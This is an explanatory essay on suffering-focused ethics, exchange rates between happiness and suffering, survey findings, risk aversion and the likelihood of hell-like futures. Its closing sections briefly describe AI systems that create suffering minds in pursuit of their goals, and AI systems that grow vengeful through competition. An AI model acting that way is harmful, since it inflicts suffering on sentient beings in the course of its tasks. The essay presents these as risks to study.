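Ord argues against the absolute view by imagining a utopia of love, excitement and joy that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its people would not suffer, but they would be left with muzak and potatoes, an example Ord borrows from Parfit. An absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this. A lexical negative utilitarian does, but would be obliged to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to stop one person from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn, even if that person thought the smell of the rose was worth it.

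Thomas Hurka has a similar example, in which we can create either billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache, or nothing at all. Some negative utilitarians accept that we should create nothing, because nobody would then exist to miss the ecstasy. That reply is of little use against Ord's utopia, because its inhabitants already exist and would all choose to keep what they have.

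These examples don't count against the weak view, but Ord doubts that the view makes sense, because happiness and suffering have no natural units. If the units measure moral importance, the exchange rate is 1 by definition, and the view becomes total utilitarianism. A video maker called Benthamite proposes a physical unit instead. One unit of happiness is that of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is that of the brain that suffers most, built from the same number. An exchange rate of two then has a definite meaning. The proposal shares the difficulties of Shulman's comparison by energy, and nobody could apply it today, but it answers Ord's charge of incoherence.

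Ord himself suggests measuring both by their contribution to a person's wellbeing, which leads to his main argument. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. Each person's wellbeing rises by 5. With an exchange rate of 10, however, the moral value of the change is

10 − 10 × 5 = −40

per person, so it would be obligatory to prevent something that everybody wants and that makes everybody better off. In ordinary life the view would condemn staying hungry to see the end of a good film.

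One response is to apply the extra weight to whole lives instead of single experiences. A hungry filmgoer whose life is going well can then make whatever trade improves it, and the asymmetry affects only lives in which suffering predominates. Contestabile (2016) lists a "weak lifetime" form in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*. A principle like Ohlsson's also doesn't apply to the filmgoer, because it concerns only suffering imposed on somebody else. These revisions keep the objection to torturing one person for another's pleasure, but they give up the claim Ord was attacking, that suffering always counts for more than happiness.

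Ord also argues that negative utilitarians who think most lives are bad on balance must regard a mother's death as a great benefit to her and prefer health systems that save few lives. Knutsson and Vinding reply that many suffering-focused views do not have this consequence, because death frustrates a person's wish to live, it may be bad in itself, and someone who stays alive can reduce the suffering of others. People who count only painful experiences can use only the third reason, which does not apply to a mother who helps nobody.

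Other replies concern how Ord presents the view. Knutsson complains that the essay makes strong claims without caveats and does not direct readers to publications that challenge them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* also accuses him of misrepresenting Popper. Ord wrote that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Even if true, this is weak evidence against the more moderate suffering-focused views, most of which his essay doesn't discuss.

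### Mogensen's argument

Andreas Mogensen reaches a lexical threshold from premises that do not mention one. He speaks of whole lives. A tortured life is extremely bad, and a lousy life is almost but not quite worth living. He begins with two claims:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
2. Any group of good lives, however many and however blissful, can be outweighed by enough lousy lives.

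He then strengthens the first claim. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand lousy ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand lousy ones, and ten billion no worse than ten trillion, which would contradict the first claim if it is about ten billion tortured lives. The same reasoning works for any other number, so even one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.

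By the second claim, there is some number of lousy lives, say a trillion, such that adding them to the world along with ten billion blissful lives would be worse than adding nobody. A single tortured life is worse than those trillion lousy lives, so adding the ten billion blissful lives with one tortured life is also worse than adding nobody. The same holds for any number of blissful lives.

The proof needs three more assumptions. The first is that, of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. The second is that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The third is that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen is most willing to give up the first, but doing so achieves little. The conclusion would still hold for a fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion. By one estimate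 he cites, the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, so ten billion would be one in a billion billion of them.

Total utilitarians reject the first claim. They accept that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony, a result known as the reverse repugnant conclusion. Mogensen, who does not endorse the lexical threshold, thinks his argument gives others a reason to accept that result too.

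Rejecting the second claim is less familiar. Nebel develops a theory that does so in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, and Mogensen explains the idea with pairs of numbers. The first number measures how well a life goes in deep and important matters, and the second how well it goes in trivial ones. Each number is added up across lives, and the second totals matter only when the first totals are equal. (Nebel's own rule is more complicated, because it ignores very small differences in the first number.) Suppose an excellent life is (1, 0), a lousy life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−5, 0). An excellent life and a trillion lousy ones add up to (1, −10¹²), which is better than nothing. A tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives, but six excellent lives make up for it. The theory thus gives suffering and happiness equal standing at the deep level and avoids the lexical threshold.

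How one judges the world as it is may also depend on the claim that enough lousy lives can always outweigh good ones. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens. If the claim is true and such animals have lives just below the neutral point, their lives could easily outweigh all human happiness. If the claim is false, an optimist can hold that the best human lives are worth more than any number of slightly bad animal lives.

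Mogensen thinks the greatest problem with the lexical threshold is that it seems to make extinction desirable. Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* that it need not, because the threshold applies only to comparisons between tortured lives and good lives. It leaves open how bad killing or violating rights would be, so someone could hold that no happiness makes up for torture and still think violent extinction worse than survival. Mogensen had already made the related point that a ranking of populations does not by itself settle what anyone should do. Vinding also objects that the suffering of the child in Omelas is mild compared with how bad suffering can be, and that a threshold could be much higher. A higher threshold makes extinction harder to justify, but it also leaves the view no different from total utilitarianism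 on most of the suffering that actually occurs.

### How ordinary people weigh happiness against suffering

An early pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman used a case similar to the torture case above. They asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and the smallest amount of pleasure that would have changed anyone's mind was 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough. The question was what people would do, so the answers may reflect reluctance to hurt a stranger rather than a view about which outcome is better.

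Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked about outcomes directly in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one experiment, with 474 American participants, some imagined a world of 1,000 people, part of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, they wanted about 76% of the people to be happy before it was better for the world to exist than not. The other participants, asked about shares of time within each life, gave an average of 75%. Both figures correspond to an exchange rate of about 3 units of happiness to 1 of suffering, if torture is as intense as falling in love, which it may not be.

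The researchers therefore told another 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the people in the imagined world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. Participants still wanted 62% of people to be happy, or 60% of the time within a life to be happy, which is about 1.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a total utilitarian would.

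The asymmetry disappeared when participants judged the addition of one person to a world. In samples of 157 and 369, they thought adding an extremely happy person was as good as adding an extremely unhappy one was bad, even if the world had been empty before. This conflicts with the common view among philosophers that adding a happy person is neutral. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in the result because he expects answers to depend on which other populations are available. A pilot study for the same project shows how much the wording matters. In it, 172 people said how many generally happy people a new world with 10 generally suffering people would need before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1.

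One of the experiments, with 356 participants, suggests that people are poor at weighing intensity. It used a scale from −100 to +100, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. When the unhappy people were at −100 and the happy ones at +1, participants asked for 82% of people to be happy, while a total utilitarian would need just over 99%. When the unhappy people were at −1 and the happy ones at +100, participants asked for 62%, while a total utilitarian would accept 1%. Taken literally, the first answer implies an exchange rate of about 0.05 units of happiness per unit of suffering, and the second a rate of about 160. Participants probably did not take the numbers literally, and seem to have attended more to how many people were happy than to how happy they were. This gives some support to Vinding's claim about neglect of intensity, but it also means that the averages don't reliably measure anyone's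 exchange rate.

In an experiment with 482 participants, 245 chose between two miserable populations. One had 1,000 people at −100, and the other had the same people plus another 1,000 at −90. Participants tended to prefer the larger population, apparently because its average was higher. Hardly any moral theory supports adding a thousand people in near-total agony for that reason. Across the whole experiment, which also covered happy populations, participants who had been told to reflect showed a weaker preference for better averages.

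Some writers have nevertheless drawn large conclusions from these data. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the total for humanity turns negative. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the public's views already favour preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. Another of the experiments, with 789 participants, gives this claim better support. Those asked about unhappy civilisations preferred smaller ones more strongly than those asked about happy civilisations preferred larger ones. At the largest sizes, participants even preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Still, an average exchange rate of 1.5 or 3 is far from a lexical threshold, and would easily permit Vinding's future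 with 10²⁴ victims. The surveys show that equal weighting is not the obvious common-sense default, but they cannot show which weighting is correct.

### Why most of these views do not imply antinatalism

Suppose a child's life will contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and will affect nobody else. A weak negative utilitarian with an exchange rate of 3 counts each unit of suffering as heavily as three units of happiness, so the life's value is 100 − 60 = +40 and they have a reason to create it. Creating it would make the world worse only if the rate exceeded 5. Someone with a rate that high would object to creating this life but would still welcome a child whose life was happy enough.

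Absolute and strictly lexical negative utilitarians will count the 20 units against having the child. But they must also count the effects on others, and a child who grows up to spare other people or animals more than 20 units reduces suffering overall. The question is therefore empirical for them, and they can accept Benatar's claim that procreation is always wrong only if they expect every child to add more suffering than it prevents. The title of Vinding's essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) describes the match between antinatalism and reducing suffering as "a case of suspicious convergence". It would be a surprising coincidence if refusing to have children, which antinatalists defend mainly for the sake of the possible child, were also the best way to help everyone else.

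On a lexical-threshold view, the happiness in an ordinary life can make up for its suffering, because that suffering stays below the threshold. But every birth carries some risk of suffering beyond the threshold, and whether that risk rules out having children depends on how the view treats small probabilities.

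## How the views weigh a small chance of a hell-like future

A choice between futures is almost always a choice between gambles, in which a terrible outcome may be possible but unlikely. On some views, the probability of that outcome determines what to do, while on others any chance above zero is enough to decide the matter.

### A gamble with one terrible outcome

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct, which would leave nothing sentient and so counts as zero. If it survives, one of three futures follows. (All the figures are invented.)

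| Future | Chance, given survival | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 70% | 100 | 1 |
| Middling | 29% | 10 | 5 |
| Hell-like | 1% | 0 | 200 |

Given survival, the expected amounts are

happiness: 0.70 × 100 + 0.29 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 72.9
suffering: 0.70 × 1 + 0.29 × 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 4.15.

The hell-like future accounts for 2 of the 4.15 units of suffering, or nearly half, although it has only one chance in a hundred.

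Now suppose that people can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same. One prevents extinction, removing the whole 10% risk. The other prevents hell, in the sense that if the hell-like future was going to happen, the middling one happens instead. With an exchange rate of k, preventing extinction is worth

0.10 × (72.9 − 4.15k) = 7.29 − 0.415k.

The overall chance of the hell-like future is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, and replacing it with the middling one adds 10 units of happiness and removes 195 of suffering. Preventing hell is therefore worth

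0.009 × (10 + 195k) = 0.09 + 1.755k.

For a total utilitarian, whose exchange rate k is 1, preventing extinction is worth 6.9 and preventing hell 1.8. Preventing hell matters more once k exceeds about 3.3, and survival counts as bad once k exceeds 72.9 / 4.15, or about 17.6. People whose k is between 3.3 and 17.6 want humanity to survive but would rather spend the money on preventing hell. For example, someone with a k of 10 values preventing extinction at 3.1 and preventing hell at 17.6.

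Both thresholds depend on the 1% chance of the hell-like future. In the next table, that chance varies, and the chance of the middling future changes so that the total stays the same.

| Chance of the hell-like future | Its share of expected suffering | Preventing hell matters more if k exceeds | Survival counts as bad if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 30.5 | 32.9 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 17.6 | 30.5 |
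| 1% | 48% | 3.3 | 17.6 |
| 5% | 84% | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.3 | 3.3 |

If the chance of hell is above about 3.5%, even a total utilitarian should prevent hell first. But total utilitarians would still favour survival even if every middling future became hell-like, a chance of 30%, because survival would be worth 70 − 0.7 − 60 = +9.3 to them. As the chance approaches zero, both thresholds approach 33.2, because the flourishing and middling futures contain some suffering too. Someone with an exchange rate of 40 would therefore reject survival in this example even if hell were impossible.

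Caviola and colleagues found survey averages of about 1.5 and 3, both below the threshold of 3.3. If the chance of hell is 2%, the threshold falls to 1.7, so someone with a rate of 3 would choose to prevent hell, while someone with a rate of 1.5 would still choose to reduce extinction risk. The choice also depends on costs. If the same money removed only a tenth of the extinction risk, that project would be worth 0.69 to a total utilitarian, who would then choose to prevent hell.

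### Views on which the odds matter less

Absolute and strictly lexical negative utilitarians compare expected suffering first. Survival brings an expected 4.15 units of suffering and extinction brings none, so they prefer extinction as an outcome. They would prefer it even if the hell-like future were impossible, because the flourishing future contains one unit of suffering.

A lexical-threshold view is more sensitive to the details. Suppose that only the hell-like future contains suffering beyond the threshold. Preventing extinction raises the chance of that future from 0.9% to 1%, and no amount of happiness can make up for this, so the view implies that survival is worse than extinction. It would imply the same if the chance were one in a billion, but if the chance were exactly zero, it would imply that survival is better. Since nobody can be sure that the chance is zero, defenders of the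 view must either accept that survival is bad or add a rule for small probabilities.

People who hold these views could ignore any chance below, say, one in a million. But a 1% chance of hell could be made up of 100,000 different scenarios, each with a chance of one in ten million, and the rule would dismiss them all. To avoid this, they would have to add up similar scenarios before applying the rule, and the answer would then depend on which scenarios they consider similar. The rule also doesn't apply to a flourishing future so large that someone in it is almost certain to suffer unbearably.

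Under Benatar's asymmetry, the 72.9 units of happiness give no reason to create the people who would enjoy them, but the 4.15 units of suffering count against creating them. He would therefore think it better for humanity to die out even if the chance of hell were zero, and a 1% chance would only make extinction better by a larger margin. Unlike an absolute negative utilitarian, he also counts the interests of people who already exist.

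The 1% matters most on the more moderate Asymmetry, on which creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones is neutral. If every life in the flourishing and middling futures contains more happiness than suffering, those futures count as zero, and the hell-like one contributes 0.01 × −200 = −2. If we consider only future people, any chance of hell therefore makes survival bad rather than neutral.

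### Upside-focused and downside-focused views

Lukas Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if following it in practice mainly means making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly means securing very good ones. A view's label depends on forecasts as well as values. In the gamble, total utilitarianism is upside-focused when the chance of hell is 1% and downside-focused when it is 5%. Gloor classes it as upside-focused in the real world because he thinks there is more happiness to create than suffering to prevent.

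He illustrates the difference with four futures that all last equally long:

- In "astronomical suffering", a vast population spreads through space. Nine tenths of its members suffer moderately all their lives, the rest suffer severely or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness.
- In "business as usual", life on Earth continues for ever as it is now, with its poverty, disease and factory farms.
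- In "small paradise", suffering has ended and everyone on Earth is always happy.
- "Astronomical paradise" is the same but extends across many galaxies.

Both kinds of view can rank these futures in the same order but differ on how far apart they are in value. On an upside-focused view, the largest gap is between astronomical paradise and the rest, and small paradise may hardly count as a success. On a downside-focused view, the largest gap is between astronomical suffering and business as usual. A "flawed paradise", in which 1% of lives are spent in constant misery, is near the top on upside-focused views, near business as usual on weakly downside-focused views, and well below that, toward astronomical suffering, on strongly downside-focused views.

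Gloor also supposes that business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10% chance. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise, and another would cut the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point. He argues that the second project prevents far more suffering, because under business as usual suffering is confined to one planet. So for someone with downside-focused values, helping to build utopia is a poor use of effort, however welcome utopia would be.

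He estimates that a view becomes downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100 times as important as creating the best possible happiness, though he also mentions 1,000 times to be cautious. Both figures are much higher than the 3.3 in the gamble, partly because he is comparing extremes, whereas k in the gamble multiplies all suffering, including mild suffering. Applying k only to the suffering in the hell-like future, and counting the rest one for one, makes the gamble more like his comparison. At a 1% chance of hell, the two projects are then equal when k is about 3.5. That figure would rise to 100 if the chance of hell fell to about one in 2,800, and to 1,000 if it fell to about one in 28,000.

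Gloor's cut-off therefore combines a moral comparison with an optimistic forecast, so someone who expects a worse future should use a lower cut-off. He warns that such numbers are uncertain, since presumably nobody has experienced either extreme.

One reader objected that the labels group the wrong views together. A weak negative utilitarian and a total utilitarian agree about the value of most outcomes, yet the labels may group the weak negative utilitarian with people who would prefer an empty world. Gloor replied that views tend to converge on two sets of priorities for the long-term future, whatever their theoretical differences. That justifies using the labels to choose projects, but they are misleading about extinction. Two people in the gamble with exchange rates of 10 and 20 would both prevent hell first, but only one would want humanity to survive.

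### When rare events hold most of the total

In the gamble, a future with one chance in a hundred accounts for nearly half the expected suffering. Many real quantities are distributed even more unevenly. Deaths in war, for example, seem to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous events account for a large share of the deaths. Adult height, by contrast, has a thin-tailed distribution, where extreme cases are so rare that they hardly affect the total.

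Whether the largest disasters account for most of the expected harm depends on how fast disasters become rarer as they become larger. If a disaster ten times as large is always twenty times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds half as much expected harm as the step below, and the largest disasters contribute little to the total. If it is only five times as rare, each step adds twice as much as the one below, and most of the expected harm comes from the largest possible disasters.

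When the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, an uneventful record should give little reassurance. If someone could inspect fifty histories in which humanity survived, each drawn from the gamble, there is a 61% chance that none would be hell-like. The observer would then probably estimate the expected suffering at about 2.2 units, roughly half the true figure. Gloor makes a similar point about the real world. He tentatively suggests that the severity of s-risks may follow a power law, a common type of fat-tailed distribution. If it does, we can infer little about the worst that could happen from the fact that there has been no third world war.

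Very good futures may also lie in a fat tail. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* concludes that whether preventing extinction is worthwhile depends mainly on extreme outcomes. It infers that human survival is good from the claim that agents are more likely to try to create value than its opposite. Fat tails are therefore a reason to pay attention to rare outcomes, but they don't show whether the best or the worst of them matter more.

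### The charge of fanaticism

If rare outcomes can be large enough, extremely improbable ones may decide everything. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of huge outcomes override everything that is likely to happen. To see how this affects the gamble, add a fourth future with a chance of one in a trillion and 10¹⁶ units of happiness. Its expected happiness is

10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000,

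compared with 72.9 from the other three futures together. Someone would now need an exchange rate above 2,400 to think survival bad. Then add a fifth future, equally unlikely, with 10¹⁷ units of suffering. Survival now has an expected suffering of about 100,000, and even a total utilitarian should oppose it. The original three futures no longer make any difference.

The charge of fanaticism therefore applies to both sides. Bostrom argues that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a great deal, which lets a tiny chance of an immense good decide what we should do. An extinctionist who would end a world without suffering because of the slightest risk that suffering would return lets a tiny chance of an immense evil decide. A lexical-threshold view is fanatical in a stronger sense. On views with a finite exchange rate, a less probable outcome must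 be larger to dominate, whereas on a lexical view the same amount of torture would have the same priority at one chance in a trillion.

Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Suppose you would accept a 1% relative reduction in your chance of a good outcome to make that outcome ten times as good. If you start with a certain good outcome and accept this trade 2,000 times, you end up with about a one in 540 million chance of an unimaginably better one. The argument works for suffering too, if a slightly smaller chance of ten times as much suffering is always worse. To avoid this conclusion, you must reject the trade at some point, although no step looks very different from the last. You could also put an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, but this has the same drawback as capping the badness of torture, which is that further victims hardly count near the limit.

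None of this shows that worrying about a 1% chance is fanatical. People insure their houses against smaller risks. Whether concern about hell-like futures is fanatical depends on how likely those futures are.

### Theories that do not simply add lives up

Another way to limit the influence of enormous populations is to deny that the value of a world is a sum. On average utilitarianism, if nobody else exists, a hell of 10¹⁷ people, each with a welfare of −2, is as bad as one of 10¹⁸ such people, because the average is −2 in both.

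But other beings exist whom the choice does not affect. Suppose this background population contains 10²⁰ beings with an average welfare of zero. Adding the smaller hell lowers the average by about 0.002, and adding the larger one lowers it by about 0.02. The larger hell is now almost ten times as bad, much as a total utilitarian would say.

Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result. As the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level set at the background population's average welfare. By a cautious estimate, about 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived on Earth over the past 500 million years, so the background population may well be large enough to matter.

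They illustrate the effect with a present generation of 10¹⁰ people and a possible future population of 10¹⁷ people with an average welfare of 2. They compare securing that future with raising the present generation's average welfare from 1 to 1.5. For an average utilitarian, securing the future is worth only about twice as much if there is no background population. It is worth about 4,000 times as much if there are 10¹³ background beings with an average welfare of zero, and about 40 million times as much if there are 10²⁰.

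The same reasoning gives average utilitarians a strong reason to prevent a vast hell-like future, unless the background beings are worse off on average than the inhabitants of the hell. Creating the hell would then, oddly, count as an improvement because it would raise the average. Tarsney and Thomas think that small wild animals may make up most of the background population and that their average welfare is probably slightly negative, at least if welfare depends only on pleasure and pain. In that case, adding bad lives would count as an improvement only if those lives were mildly bad.

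Not every theory moves towards counting happiness and suffering equally. Some egalitarian theories converge with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits the worse off a person is, making very bad lives especially urgent. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism goes much further. It ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks with each rank. If the weight shrinks by a tenth each time, a person 100 ranks higher has less than 1/30,000 of the weight. In a large enough population, so many background beings rank between any two people that a tiny benefit to the worse-off one can outweigh an astronomical benefit to the other. The theory has no lexical rule but behaves almost as if it had one, which Tarsney and Thomas consider implausible and count against it.

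One could avoid these results by ignoring beings whom present choices cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead two people with the same theory and information to work against each other, because they live at different times and so ignore different beings.

### A total utilitarian who dislikes risk

People can also give a small chance of a hell-like future more weight by changing how they deal with uncertainty, without changing how they value happiness and suffering. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that a risk-averse total utilitarian may have to prefer extinction.

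His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but it does not seem irrational to choose the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this. For three outcomes with values u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it evaluates a gamble as

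u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

One starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. The function R, which represents the person's attitude to risk, gives this weight. If R(x) = x, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If R(x) = x^1.5, an even chance gets a weight of about 0.35 instead of 0.5, so the second reserve is worth only 35 certain species to Sheila.

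Pettigrew then compares donating to two imaginary organisations. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to bring about a painless end to humanity. He calls his probabilities speculative. In the table, ε is one in ten billion.

| Future | Value | Chance without a donation | Change from the Happy Future Fund | Change from the Quiet End Foundation |
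|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | One in a million | +3ε | −2ε |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Almost 99.9% | +2ε | −2ε |
| Mediocre, with extinction within a century | 10⁶ | One in a thousand | −6ε | +6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | One in a billion | +ε | −2ε |

The Happy Future Fund makes the miserable future slightly more likely because it may secure a long future without making it happy. But it adds three times as much to the chance of the happy future, so an ordinary total utilitarian should support it. Pettigrew calculates that if R(x) = xⁿ and n is greater than 1.5, the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation best, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund worst.

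Even a mild dislike of risk has this effect because the best future begins with a chance of only one in a million. When n is 1.5, a small change in that chance gets a thousandth of the weight of the same change in the chance of the worst future. The Happy Future Fund's threefold advantage cannot make up for this.

In the worked gamble, where flourishing has a 70% chance, the same level of risk aversion changes little. For a risk-averse total utilitarian, guaranteed survival is worth

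−200 + 0.99ⁿ × 205 + 0.7ⁿ × 94,

which is 68.75 when n is 1 and about 57 when n is 1.5. It falls below the value of guaranteed extinction only if n is greater than about 6.75. Someone that averse to risk would rather see one new species for certain than have an even chance of seeing 100. Risk aversion therefore leads to Pettigrew's conclusion easily if the best futures are remote possibilities, but hardly at all if they are likely.

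Some philosophers reject Buchak's theory because it can lead people to make choices that are bad in combination. Suppose Sheila must make a similar choice the next day, but the second day's risky reserve has 100 new species exactly when the first day's has none. If she chooses the safe reserve both days, she sees 98 species, but if she chooses the risky one both days, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, under the theory she should take both risks. If she doesn't, he thinks the combined result is no more troubling than a pair of losing bets that someone makes on different evidence. Besides, humanity has only one future, so there will be no second gamble to offset the first.

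Pettigrew extends the argument to people who do not mind risk themselves. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers deciding whether to attempt a dangerous section, where a fall would injure them all. All eight value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three are too risk-averse to want to continue. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though the majority would go on. He infers that when a decision may harm others, one should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more risk-averse among them. Most people today seem to dislike risk, and future people probably will too, so everyone may have to choose as a risk-averse person would.

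This extension is weaker than the main argument. A total utilitarian cares about how happy people are, and has no obvious reason to adopt their attitudes to risk. The climbers are also the same people whether they fall or reach the summit, but the people in the miserable future would not exist in the happy one. None of them faces a gamble between the two futures, so it is unclear why their dislike of gambles should determine how a total utilitarian weighs the risk.

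One could also resist the conclusion by claiming that art and knowledge have value beyond the pleasure they give, which would make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. Pettigrew finds such adjustments rather ad hoc. In the preprint, he hopes to have made the conclusion plausible but says his argument is not definitive. In the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he notes that many will take the result as a reason to reject the moral premises instead, and he remains agnostic.

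### Risking extreme harm for other people's benefit

Pettigrew asks which gamble is best, but one can also ask whom a gamble exposes to harm. Knutsson argues that imposing a risk always needs a justification, and that it is harder to justify if the possible harm is extreme, if the victims have not consented, or if somebody else stands to benefit. It is harder still if the people who benefit are the ones deciding, or if the benefit is pure, meaning that it relieves nothing bad, like the gold in Shiffrin's example. An old hermit with no family or friends may drown when he swims for pleasure, but he has chosen the risk, and the pleasure is his. Imposing the same risk on a stranger for one's own pleasure would be much harder to defend.

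Most of these features are present if people try to fill space with happy beings and risk creating a hell instead. Future beings cannot consent, and suffering could become more intense than anything possible now. The victims would also never have had a chance of happiness, because the two futures would develop so differently that different individuals would live in them. This difference in who would exist weakens Pettigrew's appeal to future people's attitudes to risk, but it strengthens Knutsson's argument.

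Knutsson is even more critical of risking extreme suffering for goods that benefit nobody in particular, such as scientific progress or the flourishing of civilisation. He compares this to accepting the misery and death of innocent people for the sake of national glory. He also sees something selfish in a generation securing its own survival by putting later ones at risk.

His argument distinguishes between the two projects in the worked gamble. Preventing extinction raises the chance of hell from 0.9% to 1%, and the extra happiness would go to people other than the victims, whereas preventing hell exposes nobody to a new risk. The argument does not require an exchange rate above 1 or any view about whether an empty universe would be better.

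However, preventing extinction can do more than provide a pure benefit. If a war or an epidemic would otherwise kill everyone alive, stopping it also prevents billions of deaths, which Knutsson himself counts as personal disasters. The objection is stronger when the aim is to create many additional happy beings, because nobody suffers if they are never created.

The argument might also prove too much, since every generation that has children exposes some of them to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent. An antinatalist would say that this is what is wrong with having children. Knutsson need not go that far, because he thinks good enough reasons can outweigh the moral objection to imposing risk. But he gives no figure for how much risk a given benefit can justify, so his argument doesn't settle whether an extra tenth of a percentage point is too much. In practice, he recommends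 limiting efforts to prevent extinction to those that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a vast scale, or at least do not increase it. Preventing the most dangerous wars would qualify. In the gamble, a total utilitarian and a strict negative utilitarian could both support a measure that reduced the chance of hell enough while reducing the chance of extinction only a little.

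## How likely hell-like futures are

The 1% chance of a hell-like future in the worked gamble was invented. Past frequencies cannot provide a better estimate, so writers on the subject describe how vast suffering could arise and judge how plausible each scenario is. Baumann sorts the scenarios into incidental (side effects), agential (deliberate harm) and natural (processes that continue because nobody intervenes). Most of them would produce an s-risk of some sort, but far fewer would produce a hell-like future.

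### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming shows how suffering can grow even though nobody wants it. A farmer who packs more chickens into a shed and breeds them to grow faster can sell meat for less. The birds suffer pain and injury, but they cannot bargain, sue or vote, so the price of the meat does not reflect this harm. Farmers who treat their birds better have to charge more, and most shoppers buy the cheaper meat. People also eat more meat as they get richer, which increases the number of animals harmed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk guide, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

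Plantation slavery had a similar economic basis. Planters in the Americas wanted to produce sugar and cotton cheaply, and their customers in Europe rarely saw how the workers lived. But enslaved people could rebel, escape and tell others what their owners did to them, and during the nineteenth century one government after another outlawed slavery. Chickens can't resist in these ways, which may be one reason factory farming is still growing.

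Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems that can have experiences. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such minds will exist by 2050, and forecast that within five years of the first one, their combined capacity for happiness and suffering could match that of a billion humans. Respondents expected companies to produce most digital minds, and the median estimate was that humans would create only 37% of them on purpose. Most respondents thought that many digital minds would claim to have experiences or to deserve protection, but expected the public to underestimate how much these minds can feel.

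Some victims might be hard to notice. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, describes "suffering subroutines", small programs that a larger system runs and that resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to suffer. He also imagines scientists simulating the evolution of animals on many planets, including the painful early deaths, and rival machines simulating battles in detail to plan for war. Althaus and Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk argue that a powerful system with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly.

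This mechanism works only if painful computation is cheaper or more useful than painless computation. One critic suggested that pain evolved as a rough substitute for calculations that a designed machine could perform directly, so nobody would need to build it in. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents also thought that happier minds might be more productive and sell better. Much depends on whether engineers could remove the pain without raising costs or losing performance, which nobody knows. If removing it costs nothing, mild concern for the victims will be enough to prevent it, but the record of farming suggests that mild concern achieves little when preventing suffering costs money.

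### Cruelty, retribution and threats

Dictators have tortured and killed millions of people on purpose, but their power had limits. Their victims died, the dictators grew old, and they needed soldiers and guards who might refuse or rebel. An agential s-risk could arise if technology removed these limits. A cruel ruler might gain control of advanced machines, use them to replace the soldiers and guards, and create artificial victims who do not die and are easy to copy. If the machines' goals stayed fixed, the cruelty could continue long after the ruler's death. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide adds that AI systems might themselves become vengeful if competition between them favoured vengefulness, as evolution apparently did in humans.

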